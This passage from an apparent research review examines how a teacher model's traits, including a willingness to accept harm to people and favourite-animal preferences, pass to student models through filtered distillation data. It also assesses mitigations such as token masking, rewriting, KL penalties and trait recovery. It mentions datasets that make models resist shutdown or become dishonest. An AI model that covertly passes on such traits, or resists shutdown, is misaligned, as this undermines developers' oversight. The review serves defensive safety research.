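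On HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two benchmarks of harmful requests, neither teacher's students consistently complied more often than the other's. The harm-accepting teacher's Qwen2.5 student complied with 20.5% of HarmBench's requests and the harm-avoiding teacher's with 22.0%. This is weak evidence about whether refusal habits can pass between model families, because the teachers' own rates were nearly equal (5.5% and 5.0%), which left little difference to inherit. A developer who ran only refusal tests would therefore have found nothing wrong with either teacher.

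In a further experiment, the students trained on answers they wrote themselves, and the teacher supplied only the probability it would have given to each piece of text. The gap shrank but remained, at 7.4 points for Qwen2.5 and 9.1 for Granite. The disposition can therefore pass through the teacher's probabilities, even when the teacher writes none of the training text.

### Why science answers crossed over when numbers mostly did not

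According to Anthropic's summary of the owl research, the effect occurs only when teacher and student share a base model. Blank and colleagues confirmed this for number lists from OLMo. After training on lists from an OLMo model that preferred dogs, Qwen named the dog 5.2% of the time, down from 10.1% before training. Other groups have since found exceptions. Tang and colleagues (a different group from Tang and Yen) measured small but statistically significant transfer between Pythia and OLMo, pooled over six preferences. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) also reports weak transfer between base models.

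Imprinting is much larger than these exceptions, and the data probably explain part of the difference. Prose carries associations that most models share, while bare numbers mostly carry none. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) used a Qwen model with a favourite animal to answer everyday Alpaca prompts and competition mathematics problems. After they filtered out every visible reference to the animal, a Llama student still named it 34% of the time. Mathematics answers alone passed on too little of the preference to study. Tang and Yen's science answers fall between these two kinds of text.

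The answers may also contain faint clues that a careful reader could find. Feng and colleagues note that people and judge models can often identify the hidden preference in an earlier dataset of filtered Alpaca answers, which also transferred the preference across model families. Tang and Yen's answers contain no harmful requests or refusals, and their teachers differ mostly in ordinary words and formatting. Still, the harm-accepting teacher's characteristic words include "rather" and "highlights", which could reflect a way of weighing options. It is therefore unclear whether imprinting is subliminal learning in the strict sense.

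Transfer also depends on the kind of trait. Every assistant already has some way of weighing harm against a goal, so training only has to adjust how the student does it. Prasanna and colleagues found that an animal preference transferred fairly well from Qwen to Llama, while more complicated hidden behaviors transferred much more weakly between different base models.

Finally, the tests differ in sensitivity. ManagerBench offers two options, and many of the students were near the middle of the scale, where a small change in preference changes many answers. The odds of avoiding harm (the share of safe choices divided by the share of harmful ones) were 0.45 for one Qwen2.5 student and 1.42 for the other, about 3.2 times as high. If an animal's share of answers starts at 1%, multiplying its odds by 3.2 raises it only to about 3%. The same change in odds could therefore have a large effect on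 ManagerBench scores and a barely noticeable one on answers about favourite animals.

This explanation is an inference, since no experiment has changed the data, the trait and the test one at a time. It fits all the results if strong transfer through almost arbitrary data requires a shared base model but transfer through prose does not.

### The same meaning in other words

In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested how much a teacher can pass on when it cannot choose the content. They gave GPT-4.1 nano a favourite animal and had it paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. A judge model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal. They then trained the student, also GPT-4.1 nano, on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

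The student named the dolphin 19.1 percentage points more often, and the eagle 11.1 points more often, than a student whose teacher had no favourite. The increase was between two and four points for the elephant, wolf and owl, and for the owl it could have been chance.

Gisler and colleagues then had the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrase insults to dolphins, such as a sentence calling them vicious bullies. The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. A neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults had no significant effect, so frequent mention of dolphins was not the cause. A second judge found that the teacher had softened the insult in fewer than 0.5% of the accepted paraphrases, probably too few to explain the rise.

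Developers often have a model reword human text to get more training data from it. The reworded text is not as safe as the original for a student with the same base model as the rewriter, though developers may assume it is. Gisler and colleagues did not test students with a different base model.

### Ordinary data with unexpected effects

Training data can also change behaviour in ways unrelated to a teacher's traits. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, 2026) collected 6,575 datasets that look like normal instruction data but each cause one of eight unwanted behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. Many of the datasets had the same effect on models of other families and sizes.

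Machine-learning researchers who read samples from 64 of the datasets were 63% accurate at identifying a behaviour that the data would cause, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for a frontier language model. Larger models were not reliably better at this than smaller ones.

Ye and colleagues searched for these datasets on purpose, so the number can't be used to estimate how common such data are in normal training. They also cite an accidental case, a business-skills dataset that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7 and later found had made the model more dishonest. Testing the teacher might not prevent a case like this, because the cause may lie in the content of the examples rather than in a tendency of the model that wrote them.

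### Leaving out the tokens where the teachers diverge

Leaving divergence tokens out of the loss stopped the transfer in the number experiments. Tang and Yen tried the same with their science answers, where about 2% of positions are divergence tokens. As a control, they left out the same number of positions where the teachers agreed.

| Student | Positions left out | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap in points |
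|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 31.0% | 58.7% | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random | 31.0% | 58.1% | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Divergence tokens | 31.7% | 51.3% | 19.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | None | 28.1% | 51.5% | 23.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Random | 27.5% | 53.6% | 26.1 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Divergence tokens | 36.8% | 46.3% | 9.5 |

The gap fell by 29% for Qwen2.5 and 59% for Granite, with no significant loss of accuracy on science questions. The Granite result is fairly convincing, but the Qwen2.5 result is less so because 19.6 points is within the range the gap covered when only the random seed changed. The Qwen2.5 reduction also came almost entirely from the harm-avoiding teacher's student becoming less careful, while the student a developer would want to repair hardly improved.

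Another drawback is that finding divergence tokens requires a second teacher that differs from the first in the unwanted trait. A developer who has such a model and can tell that it is the better one could use it as the teacher instead.

### Rewriting, mixing and repeating the answers

If the signal lies in one model's choice of words, having another model rewrite the answers might remove it. Tang and Yen had the untrained versions of their three students rewrite the answers, using an instruction adapted from Gisler and colleagues. In all nine combinations of rewriter and student, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher was still more careful than the student of the harm-accepting teacher. After Qwen2.5 rewrote the text, over 90% of the words from divergence positions still appeared somewhere in it, and about two thirds of those words were divergence tokens again.

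Rewriting also introduced new effects. When Ministral rewrote the answers, every Qwen2.5 student avoided harm less often than before training. Even the student of the harm-avoiding teacher fell by 10.1 points. Ministral rarely avoids harm, so it may have acted as a second teacher. However, Granite also avoids harm less often than Qwen2.5, and its rewriting left two of the three Qwen2.5 students avoiding harm more often than before training. A rewriter's own score apparently doesn't predict whether its rewriting will make students avoid harm more or less often.

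Prasanna and colleagues compared several treatments by how much of the unwanted preference passed from Qwen to Llama and how much mathematical ability the student kept:

| Treatment | Names the teacher's animal | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 77% |
| Rewriting only the prompts | 22% | 78% |
| Rewriting the answers in pieces | 11% | 73% |
| Rewriting whole answers | 5% | 53% |

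Rewriting whole answers reduced the preference more than the other two kinds of rewriting, but it shortened the solutions and removed much of the reasoning the student was supposed to learn. Repetition was the effective treatment that needed the fewest resources. Training 16 times on 1,000 examples, instead of once on 16,000, cut the preference to 2% and left the mathematics score about the same. Prasanna and colleagues suspect that a student who sees the same examples repeatedly memorises their wording instead of the pattern behind them. For an instruction dataset, however, cutting 16,000 prompts to 1,000 discards most of the variety that Self-Instruct is meant to create.

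Diluting the teacher's answers helps only if the developer has cleaner answers to mix in. In Tang and Yen's experiment, replacing half of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the original model's raised harm avoidance from 31.0% to 47.4% for Qwen2.5 and from 28.1% to 38.2% for Granite. Prasanna and colleagues had no clean teacher of equal ability, so they mixed in answers from the student itself, which reduced both the preference and the gain in mathematics.

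### Safety training after distillation

Developers usually follow distillation with safety training. Tang and Yen tested whether such training could override what the student had inherited, starting with supervised training on 5,000 responses from a public safety dataset. This lowered harm avoidance in the harm-accepting teacher's students from 31.0% to 3.5% for Qwen2.5 and from 28.1% to 4.1% for Granite. Both students then complied with about 60% of HarmBench's requests and became less accurate on science questions.

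This result probably reflects the dataset or the settings more than supervised safety training in general, since Bianchi and colleagues made LLaMA models safer by mixing a few hundred safety examples into ordinary instruction data. Still, the result shows that a dataset's label doesn't guarantee its effect, so developers have to measure that effect.

Preference optimisation worked better. It trains a model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Tang and Yen used pairs based on the same prompts:

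| Student and teacher | Harm avoidance before | Harm avoidance after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, original teacher | 45.6% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5, harm-accepting teacher | 31.0% | 39.3% |
| Granite, original teacher | 44.7% | 72.5% |
| Granite, harm-accepting teacher | 28.1% | 65.5% |

Compliance with harmful requests also fell. The teacher's influence remains visible after this treatment, as Tang and Yen stress, but the practical outcome differs between the two students. The harm-accepting teacher's Granite student ended up far more careful than any untreated Granite student, while its Qwen2.5 student still avoided harm less often than the original teacher's student had before treatment. The treatment also made the Granite student less willing to put the goal first when only property was at risk, and the rate fell from 92.7% to 75.4%. With preference pairs written specifically about such trade-offs,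 that rate fell only to 84.8%, but harm avoidance rose less (to 55.0%) and compliance with harmful requests did not change significantly.

### Keeping the student close to its base

Another approach is to limit how far the student moves during distillation. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty to the supervised loss:

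L = − Σⱼ log p(yⱼ) + λ Σⱼ KL(p₀ ‖ p)

Here p₀ is the base model's distribution over the next token, p is the student's, and KL measures how far apart they are. Both depend on the prompt and the earlier tokens, which the formula leaves out. If q is the teacher's distribution, the student that minimises this loss has

p = (q + λp₀) / (1 + λ)

When λ is 1, the student's target probability for each token is halfway between the teacher's and the base model's. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the base model gives it 0.4, the target is 0.5. The formula omits a temperature adjustment that the actual method uses. Yanagisawa and colleagues hold λ at 1 for the first of three passes over the data, then lower it steadily to zero.

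They tested this with teachers that had a favourite animal and wrote solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. Ordinary training raised the probability of naming the animal by an average of 3.3 points across five models, and the penalty cut that to 0.85. The gain in mathematics accuracy barely changed on average (22.2 points against 23.0), although Llama 3 8B lost 7.3 points. Applying the penalty early in training worked better than applying it late, perhaps because the student often picks up the trait early.

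Feng and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion about regularisation, meaning methods that constrain training. They trained Qwen on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher. The student named the cat 3% of the time after full fine-tuning and 87% of the time after the most restricted form of LoRA. Penalising weight changes also strengthened the trait, and so did more data. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also passed the trait on strongly, which contradicts the earlier claim that subliminal learning is merely a by-product of LoRA.

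Yanagisawa and colleagues penalise changes in the student's predictions on the training answers, where the trait's signal lies, while most of Feng and colleagues' methods limit changes in the weights. Feng and colleagues also chose the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer in each setting, so their results are closer to a worst case. These differences don't fully resolve the conflict, because Feng and colleagues also found that a stronger pull towards the original model's predictions increased transfer in preference optimisation. For now, a developer can't assume that gentler training is safer without testing the student. Yanagisawa and colleagues' main experiments use the same base model for teacher and student, so they don't show whether the penalty would reduce imprinting between families.

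### Finding the trait in the data

Some treatments work well but require the developer to know which trait to remove. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, limit how far the student can move along a direction that represents a known trait. Prasanna and colleagues tried inoculation prompts, which ask for the trait during training so that fitting the data changes the student's default behaviour less. A prompt about loving owls blocked a preference for owls, but one about loving animals in general worked much less well.

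Hu and colleagues try to discover the trait from the dataset alone. Their method, SALVE, looks for the system prompt that best predicts the teacher's answers, which in theory is the teacher's own. It works in two steps:

1. It trains a set of input vectors that take the place of a system prompt, while the model's weights stay fixed, to make the dataset as probable as possible.
2. It has the model put these vectors into words, one sentence at a time, and keeps the wordings that best predict the data.

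SALVE recovered 20 prompts from number lists generated by teachers with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, and 18 of them named the right animal. None of the prompts found by seven other search methods did. SALVE also recovered traits such as flattery from subsets of real preference data, even when the student was a different model from the one that guided the selection.

The theory assumes that the teacher has a system prompt and that its answers are unfiltered samples from its full probability distribution. Tang and Yen's teachers had modified weights instead of a system prompt, and their answers had been filtered for correctness. A single prompt may not reproduce such a teacher's behavior, so SALVE might return only a vague description or miss the trait.

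Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, examine how the student's weights change. If a student is trained separately on one teacher's recipes, code and history answers, the changes related to the subject should vary, while those from the teacher's trait should point in the same direction. Their method estimates this common direction without knowing the trait. The developer can then amplify it to see what the trait is, or remove it. In the animal experiments, removal suppressed the preference with almost no effect on other tasks. However, the method relies on a shared base model, and a useful habit that appears in all of a teacher's answers might be hard to separate from a harmful one.

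### The case for assessing the teacher

These results support an argument for testing the teacher as well as inspecting its answers:

1. Two teachers can write answers that pass the same checks and still produce students that behave differently.
2. The usual checks on a dataset therefore cannot rule out an unwanted inheritance.
3. No known treatment removes every such inheritance reliably.
4. Tests of the teacher can reveal the trait before it writes any training data.
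5. A developer should therefore test the teacher too.

Tang and Yen provide good evidence for the first premise across base models, and Gisler and colleagues do so within a single base model. The second premise follows if "the usual checks" means looking for errors, harmful content and references to a trait, but methods like SALVE may eventually weaken it. The third is true of the treatments tested so far, though some come close to being exceptions for simple preferences.

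The fourth premise depends on choosing the right test. The two Qwen3 teachers scored 31 points apart on ManagerBench, but both would have passed the refusal benchmarks. A developer should therefore test the teacher in the situations the student will face. For an agent, these include conflicts between its task and people's safety.

Tang and Yen deliberately made their teachers extreme, but unmodified teachers also differ. The original Qwen3-32B avoided harm in 50.6% of scenarios and the original Mistral-Small in 36.8%. Their students differed in the same direction, by 18.9 points for Qwen2.5 and about 13.7 points for both Granite and Ministral. This comparison is less controlled, because the two teachers' answers also differ in style and quality, and the question sets may not be identical. Still, it suggests that simply choosing between two popular teachers can matter about as much as some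 of the deliberate changes did.

The students are also small, with seven or eight billion parameters. A larger student might be harder to influence, or it might be better at picking up subtle patterns. Prasanna and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter Llama student still took on an animal preference from a Qwen model, so size alone does not prevent a student from inheriting simple traits. It is unclear whether size would prevent the inheritance of a disposition like harm avoidance.

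The variation between pairs is a more serious difficulty. The Mistral teachers differed by 26.8 points but their Granite students barely differed, so a developer cannot predict from a teacher's score what a particular student will inherit. They might reasonably ask why they should test the teacher at all instead of testing only the finished student.

Developers have to test the student, but that alone has two weaknesses. The test comes after they have paid for the data and the training, and its result can mislead without a comparison, as Granite's small improvement under the harm-accepting teacher shows. Testing the teacher costs much less and requires only the ability to send it prompts, so it also works for commercial models. Gisler and colleagues also recommend recording which model wrote which data so that developers can trace a problem in the student back to its source. The record should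 include the model's version and the date, because a company can change a hosted model between the test and data generation.
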